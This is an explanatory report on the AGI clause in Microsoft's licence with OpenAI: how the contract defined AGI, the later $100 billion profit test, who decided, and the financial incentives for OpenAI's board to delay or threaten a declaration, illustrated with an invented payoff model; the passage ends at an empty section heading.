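# Incentives to delay declaring AGI when commercial rights end at AGI

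## The Microsoft–OpenAI licence and its AGI limit

The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI lasted from 2019 to April 2026. Under it, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end or change once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board had the power to declare that the company had reached AGI. A declaration would have moved a great deal of money, and critics argued that this gave people a reason to delay it.

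### The bargain of 2019

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, thought the public would be worse off if a company working for its shareholders got to AGI first. It raised $130.5 million in donations, according to *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring. But by March 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and they expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft had money and a business, Azure, that rented out computing power over the internet.

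Microsoft was reluctant at first. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from a lawsuit that Musk later brought and found that Microsoft's cloud executives had turned down a large computing deal with OpenAI in 2017 because it would have cost too much. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning a pile of interchangeable chips. He changed his mind after comparing Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. In June 2019 he wrote to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that the comparison had made him "very, very worried". Bill Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella went ahead with OpenAI.

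The companies announced the deal on 22 July 2019. Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In return it got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and, GeekWire reports, an option to invest another $1 billion.

OpenAI kept ownership of its models but gave Microsoft a licence, or permission, to build them into its products and sell them. The licence is for intellectual property (IP), which for an AI company covers the trained models, the code that runs them and the methods for making them.

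OpenAI had to run its systems on Azure because Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. Separately, an exclusive licence kept OpenAI from giving Microsoft's rivals the same rights to a model. In 2019 OpenAI called Microsoft only its "preferred partner" for selling the technology. Microsoft received an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in September 2020, as Musk (2024) recounts in *Complaint*. Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models helped to lift its cloud sales before that right ended in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

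OpenAI also owed Microsoft a revenue share, which is a percentage of sales. The share was calculated before costs, so OpenAI owed it even when it was losing money. The rate was about 20 percent in early 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, so every $10 billion of sales meant about $2 billion for Microsoft. Until April 2026, Microsoft also paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products on Azure.

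### The capped-profit company

A nonprofit has no shares to sell, which makes it hard to raise a billion dollars from an investor. In March 2019, four months before the Microsoft deal, OpenAI therefore set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and called it "capped-profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

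OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. In a July 2019 email quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". Hood added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more money from Azure than from any capped return on its investment.

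The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. One example OpenAI gave was a decision about payouts to investors.

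Microsoft had no seat on this board, but it had an effective veto over changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of it. The veto did not cover the decision about AGI, which stayed with the board.

This structure lasted through several rounds of investment but ended before the clause did. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider more than its shareholders' interests. The change removed the profit caps. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all investors now hold ordinary stock, with Microsoft holding roughly 27 percent and the nonprofit 26 percent. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still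 appoints the company's directors.

### Why OpenAI kept AGI out of the licence

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, explained in the July 2019 announcement why the laboratory was licensing its technology. Computing was expensive, and building a product was the obvious way to pay for it, but that would have pulled OpenAI away from research. OpenAI (2019) instead intended "to license some of our pre-AGI technologies" and let Microsoft sell them.

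The word "pre-AGI" limited the licence to technology OpenAI builds before it reaches AGI under the contract. OpenAI was willing to trade that technology for money because it expected a successful AGI to create orders of magnitude more value than it would ever owe its investors. In a May 2019 interview, which Hedley and colleagues quote in their letter, Altman imagined OpenAI capturing all the future value in the universe and called that "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

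The profit cap dealt with part of this worry but left a large gap. It limited what Microsoft could earn on its stake as an investor, but not what it could earn as a customer by selling products built on the technology it licensed. If the licence had continued past AGI, Microsoft could have reached its cap, stopped collecting returns on its stake and kept selling AGI through Azure for as long as the licence lasted. Hood's email suggests that Microsoft's finance department knew which of these two sources of income was worth more. To keep the benefits of AGI for the public, OpenAI needed to limit the licence as well as the returns.

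Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", the last in a list of safeguards meant to keep the company to its mission (Altman 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). Hedley and colleagues suggest that the nonprofit could have offered subsidised access to such a system, or even handed control of it to a government body. Both options would be difficult if a business partner already held the commercial rights.

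In 2019, Microsoft did not seem to be giving up much. Harry Shum, who led its AI research, had visited OpenAI and reported that he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". The Reuters column calls the clause "probably an easy concession to make at the time", which seems right, since Microsoft's rights would lapse only if AGI arrived, and AGI looked distant and perhaps impossible. The concession becomes more significant as the technology improves.

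### What would end, and who would decide

OpenAI's original commercial terms with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology. Once OpenAI's board decided that the company had attained AGI, that system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to a page on OpenAI's website that VentureBeat quoted in November 2023. OpenAI also wrote that Microsoft had agreed to its request to leave AGI and its governance to the nonprofit "and the rest of humanity".

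People have read the AGI clause in two ways. On the broad reading, a declaration would have ended the whole arrangement. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void". The Associated Press (2025) likewise described a declaration as "effectively ending" the partnership. On the narrow reading, Microsoft would have lost any claim to the AGI system but kept its rights to the older models. The Jamaica Gleaner (2025) described it this way, as did Musk in the complaint.

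OpenAI's own wording fits the narrow reading better, since it excludes "such a system" and not everything that came before. Under that reading, Microsoft would still have had a valid licence to earlier models. But AI models become outdated quickly, and Microsoft would not have had much of a business selling old ones while OpenAI sold AGI to everyone else. The two readings therefore differ a good deal in law, but probably less in how much money Microsoft stood to lose.

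The decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI belonged to the nonprofit's board, which had six members in early November 2023. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was "unusual" for a board to rule on something so operationally specific, though he saw no legal obstacle. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, pointed out that this board owed its duty to the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI, and that most of its members were supposed to hold no equity in OpenAI. She would not commit on whether this was the right way to set up the decision, saying, "We may not know the answer until their Board calls it." Casey was more worried that Microsoft's commercial interests could "directly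 conflict" with those of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and he found it hard to believe that Microsoft had simply agreed to accept this.

### Versions of the agreement

Microsoft's investment grew from the original $1 billion to about $13 billion by 2023, and the companies rewrote their terms as the sums increased. These are the main versions, together with one statement that changed nothing:

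- 22 July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion, becomes exclusive cloud provider and gets a licence to pre-AGI technology, with OpenAI's nonprofit board deciding when AGI has arrived.
- 23 January 2023: OpenAI (2023) announces a further multibillion-dollar investment without mentioning the AGI terms; that year's agreement reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit.
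- 28 October 2025: OpenAI (2025) announces that an independent expert panel will verify any declaration, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products will now continue past AGI, through 2032.
- 27 February 2026: in a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) confirms that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it are unchanged.
- 27 April 2026: OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announce that the licence is no longer exclusive and that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the AGI clause.

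For most of those seven years, a contract worth billions depended on an event that nobody knew how to recognise. The Reuters column describes how other industries write contracts that depend on uncertain events. Catastrophe bonds, which pass the risk of hurricanes and floods to outside investors, have moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a named location, after vaguer terms led to bitter disputes. One dispute, over a hurricane in 2008, took five years in the courts. When a drug company buys another whose medicine is still experimental, part of the price often depends on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date. In both cases, the trigger is something neither party can decide for itself.

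OpenAI's board could delay declaring AGI. The directors had to judge whether a machine could outperform people at most economically valuable work, a factual question on which well-informed people disagree. Their answer would also have determined whether Microsoft could sell the most valuable technology OpenAI had made, so the billions of dollars at stake could have influenced their judgment.

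## What had to happen for AGI to count under the contract

Suppose that in March OpenAI finishes training a model that can do most jobs better than people. Its researchers test the model until June before they are convinced. The board declares in October that the company has reached AGI, and a group of outside experts agrees the following February. People could casually call any of those months the date AGI arrived, but Microsoft's rights had to depend on one of them.

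The example contains four separate events:

1. Attainment: a system meets the definition of AGI.
2. Belief: the people who built the system conclude that it meets the definition.
3. Declaration: OpenAI's board formally decides that the company has reached AGI.
4. Verification: someone outside OpenAI confirms the declaration.

Under the original terms, the AGI clause could end Microsoft's rights only if AGI was declared. When Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, six years after leaving its board, he described GPT-4 as the world's first AGI, as Fortune (2024) reported, but his claim could not end any of those rights. Neither could an executive's statement to an interviewer that AGI is here. From October 2025, a declaration also had to be verified. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to research IP, the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, until a panel verified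 AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

### Where delay can enter

A model can have an ability for months before anyone tests for it, so the first delay is between the model gaining the ability and people believing it has it. Giving a model a few hundred exam questions is quick, but finding out whether it could run a company's accounts for a year, deal with awkward suppliers and notice its own mistakes takes much longer. A laboratory has to choose which tests to pay for. If its managers would prefer not to know the answer, they can spend the money on something else, and there will be no embarrassing report to leak. An honest laboratory with a busy staff might make the same choice, so it is very hard to prove that this kind of delay was deliberate.

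Even when the researchers believe they have built AGI, the board still has to consider the question. Outside directors rely on executives to report the experimental results. The executives can present those results as promising but preliminary, and the directors can ask for another round of tests. The delay is deliberate in the strict sense if the directors have evidence that meets the agreed definition and postpone the declaration for commercial reasons. If the executives keep that evidence from them, the directors may be sincere when they say they have not seen AGI.

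Verification adds another delay after the declaration. Outsiders need access to the model, time to test it and some agreement about what they are testing for. A company that wanted to slow them down could dispute any of the three.

A board could also declare AGI before any system met the definition, either by mistake or to get out of a contract. Making declarations easier therefore raises the risk of a premature one, even if it reduces delay.

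### The 2019 definition

The contract's own definition became public only in May 2026, the month after the companies dropped the clause. The contract was an exhibit in the trial of a lawsuit Musk filed in August 2024. Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported that it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

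This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's Charter, except that the Charter has "systems" and the contract has "a system". Suppose OpenAI had separate models that each outperformed people in one field, such as software or law, and together covered most of the economy. The Charter's plural arguably includes such a collection, while the contract's singular arguably requires one system that can do all of that work. But OpenAI could put the models behind a single program that sends each job to the right one, and call the whole thing a system.

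The other words leave at least as much open:

- "Highly autonomous" could mean that the system works without help for an hour, or for a year.
- "Outperforms" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A system that writes slightly worse reports than a consultant, at a thousandth of the price, outperforms the consultant only on some of these.
- "Humans" could mean the average worker in a job or the best one.
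- "Most" needs something to count, and tasks, jobs, hours and wages can give different answers.
- "Economically valuable work" could mean the work people did in 2019, or the work people still do for money when the board takes its decision.

If "economically valuable work" means the work people still do for money, the standard changes as machines take over jobs, because people stop being paid for those jobs and the work that remains is what machines do badly. A board that read the definition this way could conclude almost indefinitely that AGI had not been reached, and be correct each time under that reading.

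When OpenAI announced the deal in July 2019, it wrote that an AGI would "see connections across disciplines that no human could" and would work with people on problems such as climate change and health care. The contract's definition requires neither. A system could outperform most people at most jobs without seeing any connection that no human could. A director who judged by the announcement would therefore wait longer to declare AGI than one who judged by the contract.

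### Who decided, and how anyone could object

The 36-page agreement is most likely the Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement of 2019. According to a January court order in *Musk v. Altman* (2026), its parties were Microsoft, the OpenAI nonprofit and the capped-profit company. Microsoft agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and in return got, among other things, the exclusive right to commercialise one model for one year. The board that would judge when AGI had arrived was the nonprofit's, so it belonged to a party to the contract.

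Steven Levy wrote in Wired in July 2025 that the board would use the Charter's definition and that Microsoft could challenge its decision only by suing. The companies had amended the agreement in March 2021 and January 2023, so the 2019 text may have set a different procedure from the 2025 terms Levy described. OpenAI's announcements gave no standard of proof, such as near certainty or more likely than not.

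Microsoft could have sued to remedy a premature declaration of AGI, but it would have had little reason to sue over a late one, because it would have kept its licence in the meantime. A late declaration would have harmed the public, whom the nonprofit exists to benefit, but the public had not signed the contract.

Under charity law, California's attorney general or a donor might also have been able to argue that OpenAI's directors were betraying the charity by refusing to recognise AGI. In *Musk v. Altman*, the court explained that the attorney general and people with a special interest in a charitable trust can sue to enforce it, and found that Musk could bring such a claim as a donor. Whoever sued would have had to prove that a system met the definition, and OpenAI would have held nearly all the evidence.

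The trial did not clarify the definition. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case", and The Information reported on the day of the closing arguments that AGI had "eluded direct discussion". The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises to a charity, so neither side needed to establish what "most economically valuable work" means.

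There is also some doubt about whether Microsoft's rights would have ended when OpenAI attained AGI or when its board declared it. OpenAI licensed its "pre-AGI technologies". If "pre-AGI" means before attainment, the licence never covered a system that met the definition, and a late declaration would only have acknowledged this. Microsoft might have spent months selling something it had no right to sell. If "pre-AGI" means before a declaration, the licence covered everything until the board declared AGI, and each month of delay gave Microsoft another month of legitimate sales. OpenAI's public description of the board's role fits better with the second reading, which also makes delay more useful to Microsoft.

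### The $100 billion test

Everything publicly reported about the next version of the test comes from journalists and documents other than the agreement itself. In a December 2024 passage that Willison reproduces, The Information reported that under the undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. Levy later reported that the contract's term for this threshold was "sufficient AGI".

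The number is less arbitrary than it looks. It reflects the limits on investors' returns, which the order in *Musk v. Altman* gives for Microsoft:

| Date | Microsoft invested | Microsoft could receive up to |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion |

These limits add up to $92 billion, the same target return for Microsoft that California Insider reported in its coverage of the trial. Microsoft's share therefore accounted for most of the $100 billion. In effect, the companies had agreed that a system would not be AGI until it could earn enough to pay Microsoft its maximum return. That is a sensible condition for an investor to want, but it has little to do with the system's intelligence.

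The $100 billion test also has little to do with whether the public would benefit. An OpenAI witness testified that the profit cap for the company set up in 2019 was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after the company reached that cap. If the cap was still that high in 2023, a system could have passed the test and left nothing for the nonprofit.

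Microsoft's limit on its 2023 investment was also due to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025. Two increases would take it from $60 billion to $72 billion and then to $86.4 billion, bringing Microsoft's total, with its older investments, to $118.4 billion. If the agreement tied sufficient AGI to whatever the investors could claim at the time, rather than to a fixed sum, the threshold would have risen each year the board waited. The Information's wording suggests that the agreement did so, since it describes the test as the investors' maximum profits and gives $100 billion only as the total.

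The profit caps ended in October 2025, so the profit test no longer had a maximum to refer to. OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI was unchanged, but they did not state it, and it is unclear whether the profit test remained in some form.

### Profit earned or profit expected

The Information described the 2023 test as an ability to generate $100 billion in profits. Levy reported that OpenAI only had to provide evidence that its models would generate that much, and did not need to have earned it already.

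A test based on the ability to earn profit gives OpenAI much more discretion than one based on profit already earned. An auditor can check past profit in a company's accounts, but the ability to earn profit has to be forecast, and this forecast reportedly had no time limit. A system that made $5 billion a year would take 20 years to reach $100 billion, and AI companies tend to replace their models within a year or two. If each model had to earn the money before its replacement arrived, the test would be extremely hard to pass, whereas almost any thriving AI business would eventually pass if profits from a model's successors counted.

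It is unclear whether the profit test replaced the Charter's definition or was added to it. Maxwell (2024), in *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'*, relayed The Information's report as meaning that the companies would have AGI "once" OpenAI had a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. On that version, any system that could earn the money is AGI. The Information's phrase was "only when", which means that a system that can't earn the money is not AGI, but one that can might still fail for some other reason.

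Levy's account supports the "only when" reading. He wrote that OpenAI's board had to make two determinations before the company could deny Microsoft its new technology. The board had to find that the technology was AGI under the Charter's definition and that it was sufficient AGI. The profit test was therefore an additional requirement, and the meaning of "most" and "outperforms" in the Charter's definition was still open to dispute.

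According to Levy, OpenAI's board could decide by itself that the company had AGI, but Microsoft had to agree that the system could generate the profits required for AGI to count as sufficient. Microsoft could not unreasonably refuse, and a court might have had to settle a dispute.

Microsoft and OpenAI could easily have had a reasonable disagreement about a $100 billion forecast. Microsoft could have assumed lower prices, stronger competitors or higher computing bills than OpenAI did, and a judge would have struggled to call any of these assumptions unreasonable before the forecast years had passed. The 2023 terms therefore protected Microsoft against a hasty declaration, but they also created a new source of delay, because OpenAI's board could have been ready to declare AGI and still have spent a long time arguing with Microsoft about the forecast.

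### Three difficult cases

A model that OpenAI uses only inside its own laboratory can count as AGI under the 2019 definition, which depends on performance and not on whether outsiders can buy the model. Suppose such a model writes the code, plans the experiments and does most of what the researchers used to do. All the evidence of its abilities would come from AI research in that laboratory. This would not prove that the model could teach children or manage a warehouse, and OpenAI might have no commercial reason to find out. Its directors could then truthfully say that they had seen no proof of AGI.

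In 2019, OpenAI could apparently have kept a strong model to itself without calling it AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". The amendments of 2021 and 2023 expanded Microsoft's rights and may have limited OpenAI's ability to withhold a model.

Whether an internal model passes the profit test depends on how the word "ability" is read. If OpenAI had to have earned the $100 billion, a model it never sold might never qualify, and the company could put off meeting the test indefinitely by not releasing the model. If the ability to earn the money was enough, the model could qualify, but OpenAI would have to forecast the profits of a product with no customers. A board that wanted to delay would only need to make a cautious forecast, which directors are usually praised for doing.

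A model might beat people at nearly all desk work but be unable to do physical work. Whether it meets the 2019 definition depends on whether the board measures work by wages or by jobs. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 45 work at desks and earn $100,000 each, while the other 55 do physical work and earn $50,000 each. The desk workers earn 62 percent of the wages. If the model outperforms people at nine-tenths of the desk work, it can do work that accounts for about 56 percent of wages but only about 40 percent of jobs.

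This model is AGI if the board counts wages but not if it counts jobs. The words "economically valuable" perhaps favour wages, but the definition has no formula, so a director could choose either method in good faith. A director with a reason to delay could choose jobs without saying anything false.

The profit test wouldn't resolve this. Desk work generates a great deal of money, so the model might well be able to earn $100 billion from it alone. Its failure at physical work would be irrelevant if profit was enough, but if the model also had to meet the Charter's definition, as Levy reported, the board would still have to decide what "most" means.

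The two tests differ most clearly for a system that is very profitable but not general. Suppose OpenAI built a model that could only design drugs but could generate $100 billion in profit. Drug design is a tiny part of the world's work, so the model would plainly fail the 2019 definition, and that wording leaves the board almost no discretion to decide otherwise. On Maxwell's version of the 2023 test, however, the model would be AGI, and Microsoft could lose rights as a result. On Levy's version, the model would fail the Charter's definition regardless of its profits.

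OpenAI could also have AGI by the 2019 definition but no prospect of making $100 billion from it. Suppose its system outperformed people at nearly everything, but so did the systems of several competitors. Competition might push prices down towards the cost of running the computers. Under the 2023 terms as Levy described them, Microsoft would then keep its rights to OpenAI's system because it wasn't profitable enough.

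## Who gains from an early declaration and who from a late one

OpenAI's board had enough discretion over the definition of AGI to declare it early as well as late. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that a contractual threshold changes both companies' incentives and may "reward postponement". This is right about Microsoft, which kept its full rights as long as OpenAI did not declare AGI. But OpenAI was the company granting the licence. If the AGI clause had been the companies' only connection, OpenAI would have gained by declaring AGI as soon as it could defend the decision in court, because it could then have stopped sharing its best technology and its revenue. OpenAI gains from delay only if the harm from a declaration outweighs these benefits.

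The argument that the clause encouraged OpenAI to wait therefore depends on what OpenAI stood to lose by declaring AGI. It stood to lose mostly computing power and outside funding, in amounts that changed a good deal between 2019 and 2026.

### Microsoft

Microsoft had the most to lose from a declaration. In April 2022, as the company prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had put Microsoft's software on its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft, then a small supplier, grew into the more valuable company. GeekWire reports that Nadella, testifying in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft was, in his words, "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". It couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it took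 scarce computing power away from its own AI teams.

Microsoft also had little freedom to prepare a replacement. The news site The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030. The companies lifted that restriction in October 2025. Before then, a declaration could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's AGI while it was still barred from building its own, unless the restriction lapsed on the same day.

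Microsoft had a stake as an investor as well as the licence. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the figure as a target. GeekWire calculated that the return could roughly double within four years with the 20 percent annual increase from 2025. In the court's list, that increase applied only to the 2023 investment, so Microsoft's total would reach about $156 billion in that time. Nadella confirmed the memo's figures but told the jury that the return could just as easily have been zero.

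A declaration would not have cancelled this stake. It might even have helped Microsoft collect its $92 billion, since OpenAI could have become very profitable by keeping AGI to itself. Microsoft could therefore have gained as an investor, but it would have lost more as a licensee. After October 2025, for example, Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI. For each dollar of revenue share that OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would have lost a dollar of income and gained a 27 percent interest in the dollar OpenAI kept, leaving it 73 cents worse off, ignoring taxes. Under the earlier terms, it would also have lost the right to build products on OpenAI's newest system.

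### OpenAI's company and its nonprofit

The most measurable gain from a declaration for OpenAI's for-profit company was that it could stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Reuters wrote in early 2026 that this payment, about 20 percent of sales, "essentially goes away if AGI occurs". On sales of $20 billion, OpenAI would keep an extra $4 billion a year, just as it was preparing to offer its stock to the public. A declaration could end little else apart from Microsoft's access to research IP, because by then Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models ran through 2032 with or without AGI.

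Before October 2025 OpenAI had more to gain, because a declaration would also have made it the only seller of its best model. But it also had more to lose, because its systems ran on Microsoft's computers and it needed Microsoft's permission to go elsewhere. In June 2024 Microsoft agreed to an exception that let OpenAI make a $10 billion computing deal with Oracle, and it later cut the price it charged OpenAI for cloud services, according to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft could have refused both requests, and it would probably have been less generous if it had just lost its licence.

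The nonprofit's interests differed from the company's. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and a declaration was the way to take it out of Microsoft's licence. If the directors cared only about the mission and were confident they had AGI, they had a good reason to declare it promptly and accept some financial damage. But the mission could also have given them a reason to wait, because a company that lost its computing supply might fall behind less careful competitors, leaving the nonprofit to govern an AGI that hardly anyone used.

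The nonprofit's financial interest was closer to the company's, particularly after the restructuring. Under the earlier profit caps, it might have received nothing for many years. Afterward it held 26 percent of the stock, so it gained about 26 cents from every dollar that OpenAI stopped paying Microsoft and bore the same share of the loss if a dispute damaged the company.

The nonprofit also probably could not have worked out for itself which course was better. Nadella testified that he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. The directors, most of whom joined after Altman's brief removal in November 2023, relied on the company's executives for evidence about the model and would also have had to ask them how much a declaration would cost.

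### Staff and other investors

OpenAI's employees owned part of the company, so they too would have gained if it stopped paying Microsoft. But they would have lost if Microsoft sued, especially if the case delayed the stock-market listing that would let them sell their shares easily. Some researchers may also want the credit for building AGI. Others may prefer to describe progress in stages, with no single point at which AGI is reached, as some of them did in "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", a paper that OpenAI withheld. It is hard to say whether the staff as a whole would have favored an early or a late declaration.

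SoftBank's position was clearer in 2025. The Japanese investment company would eventually have shared in the benefits of a declaration, but in the meantime it needed OpenAI and Microsoft to stay on good terms. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing* reports that $20 billion of SoftBank's promised investment depended on OpenAI overhauling its governance by the end of the year. OpenAI could not complete the overhaul without Microsoft's approval. If OpenAI had declared AGI that summer and Microsoft had responded by refusing approval, OpenAI could have lost SoftBank's money as well as Microsoft's support.

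### A simple model

These gains and losses fit into a short formula. Suppose OpenAI is deciding whether to declare AGI, and let:

- s be what OpenAI gains each year from ending its partner's rights;
- d be the value of the support it loses each year, such as cheap computing;
- r be the discount rate, which converts future money into its value today;
- C be the one-off cost of the dispute, including lawyers, lost investment and months of distraction.

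If OpenAI cares only about money, it declares AGI only if

(s − d) / r > C

The left side is the value today of a net gain received every year forever. At a discount rate of 10 percent, $1 billion a year is worth $10 billion, because $10 billion invested at 10 percent would produce $1 billion a year.

The following figures are invented. Ending the partner's rights would bring OpenAI $4 billion a year but lose it $3 billion a year in support. The net gain of $1 billion a year is worth $10 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent. The resulting dispute would cost OpenAI $15 billion. Declaring AGI would leave OpenAI $5 billion worse off, so it waits.

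The calculation doesn't depend on what the system can do. OpenAI would save $5 billion by not declaring AGI even if it had overwhelming evidence that its model met the definition. If the directors postponed the declaration for this reason, the delay would be deliberate.

Now suppose OpenAI finds other suppliers of computing power, and the support it would lose falls from $3 billion a year to $2 billion. The net gain doubles to $2 billion a year, which is worth $20 billion. This is more than the $15 billion cost of the dispute, so OpenAI declares AGI. The model and the licence have not changed, but OpenAI depends less on its partner. Declaring AGI is worthwhile for OpenAI when the lost support is below $2.5 billion a year.

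Changes in sales or in the cost of a dispute can have the same effect, as these invented cases show at a discount rate of 10 percent:

| Case | s, per year | d, per year | (s − d) / r | C | OpenAI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young company with few sales | $0.5bn | $3bn | −$25bn | $15bn | Waits |
| Larger company, still dependent | $4bn | $3bn | $10bn | $15bn | Waits |
| Other suppliers available | $4bn | $2bn | $20bn | $15bn | Declares |
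| Sales double, same dependence | $8bn | $3bn | $50bn | $15bn | Declares |
| Dispute becomes cheaper | $4bn | $3bn | $10bn | $5bn | Declares |

The model suggests that OpenAI's reason to delay was strongest when it was small and weakened as it grew. In its early years it had little revenue to share and could hardly have trained its models without Microsoft. By November 2025 it had signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud services, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS*. Three months later, GeekWire reports, the companies expanded that contract by $100 billion over eight years.

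OpenAI had also promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure, so it still depended heavily on Microsoft. But the promise made Microsoft dependent on OpenAI too. Cutting OpenAI off would have put that revenue at risk, which probably made Microsoft less likely to do it and reduced the support OpenAI could expect to lose.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that OpenAI would keep its gain forever, but under the deal in place in 2025, Microsoft's rights were due to expire in 2030 anyway. With five years left, a net gain of $2 billion a year is worth about $7.6 billion, well short of the $15 billion cost of the dispute, so the company that found other suppliers would go back to waiting. It would need nearly 15 years of gains to cover the dispute.

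OpenAI could also gain from a short delay even when declaring immediately would pay. If the lost support is worth $2 billion a year, declaring now leaves OpenAI $5 billion better off, a $20 billion gain minus the $15 billion cost of a dispute. But if OpenAI needs its partner's approval for a restructuring, and expects a dispute to cost only $5 billion once it has that approval in a year, declaring then would be worth $15 billion, or about $13.6 billion today. OpenAI would therefore do better to get the approval before declaring AGI. In the summer of 2025 it was waiting for Microsoft's approval, so it had this reason to delay as well as its dependence on Azure.

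A court might also reject the declaration. If OpenAI thinks it has an even chance of winning, the $20 billion gain is worth only $10 billion to it, so starting a dispute that costs $15 billion would be foolish. Better evidence that the system is AGI raises OpenAI's chance of winning, and so the value of declaring. The facts about the system affect the calculation only in this way, and this does little to prevent delay because OpenAI needs no evidence to delay.

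The formula describes the financial pressure on OpenAI's directors. Its largest omission is that they were supposed to consider more than money, and a conscientious board could have resisted that pressure.

### Why a threat can be worth more than a declaration

OpenAI could also profit from the clause without ever declaring AGI, by agreeing to give it up for a payment. In the case where a declaration would leave OpenAI $5 billion better off, suppose it would cost Microsoft $30 billion in lost rights and legal bills, which is also an invented figure. Microsoft should then be willing to pay up to $30 billion to remove the clause, and OpenAI should accept anything over $5 billion. At a price of $17 billion, OpenAI ends up $12 billion better off than if it had declared AGI, and Microsoft saves $13 billion. Both can gain because they avoid a costly dispute and Microsoft keeps supporting OpenAI.

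Once OpenAI declares AGI, it can no longer offer to give up the clause in exchange for concessions. It therefore has a reason to keep a declaration possible during negotiations, neither making one nor ruling one out. Vague remarks about how close AGI might be help it do this, while a clear public test of whether AGI has arrived would make it harder.

The threat to declare AGI can be valuable to OpenAI even when carrying it out would lose money. Microsoft could ignore the threat if it knew that a declaration would leave OpenAI $5 billion worse off, but it can't see OpenAI's estimates, and a nonprofit board might declare AGI for reasons other than profit. If Microsoft thinks it has a one-in-five chance of losing $30 billion, its expected loss is $6 billion, and it should pay up to that amount to remove the risk. OpenAI's negotiators benefit from not controlling the board, because they can truthfully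 say that the decision isn't theirs.

OpenAI asked for the clause to protect the public, but the two companies could agree on a price for removing it without asking anyone else. The public would benefit from that deal only if OpenAI's nonprofit received a good share of the money and spent it well.

### The negotiations of 2025

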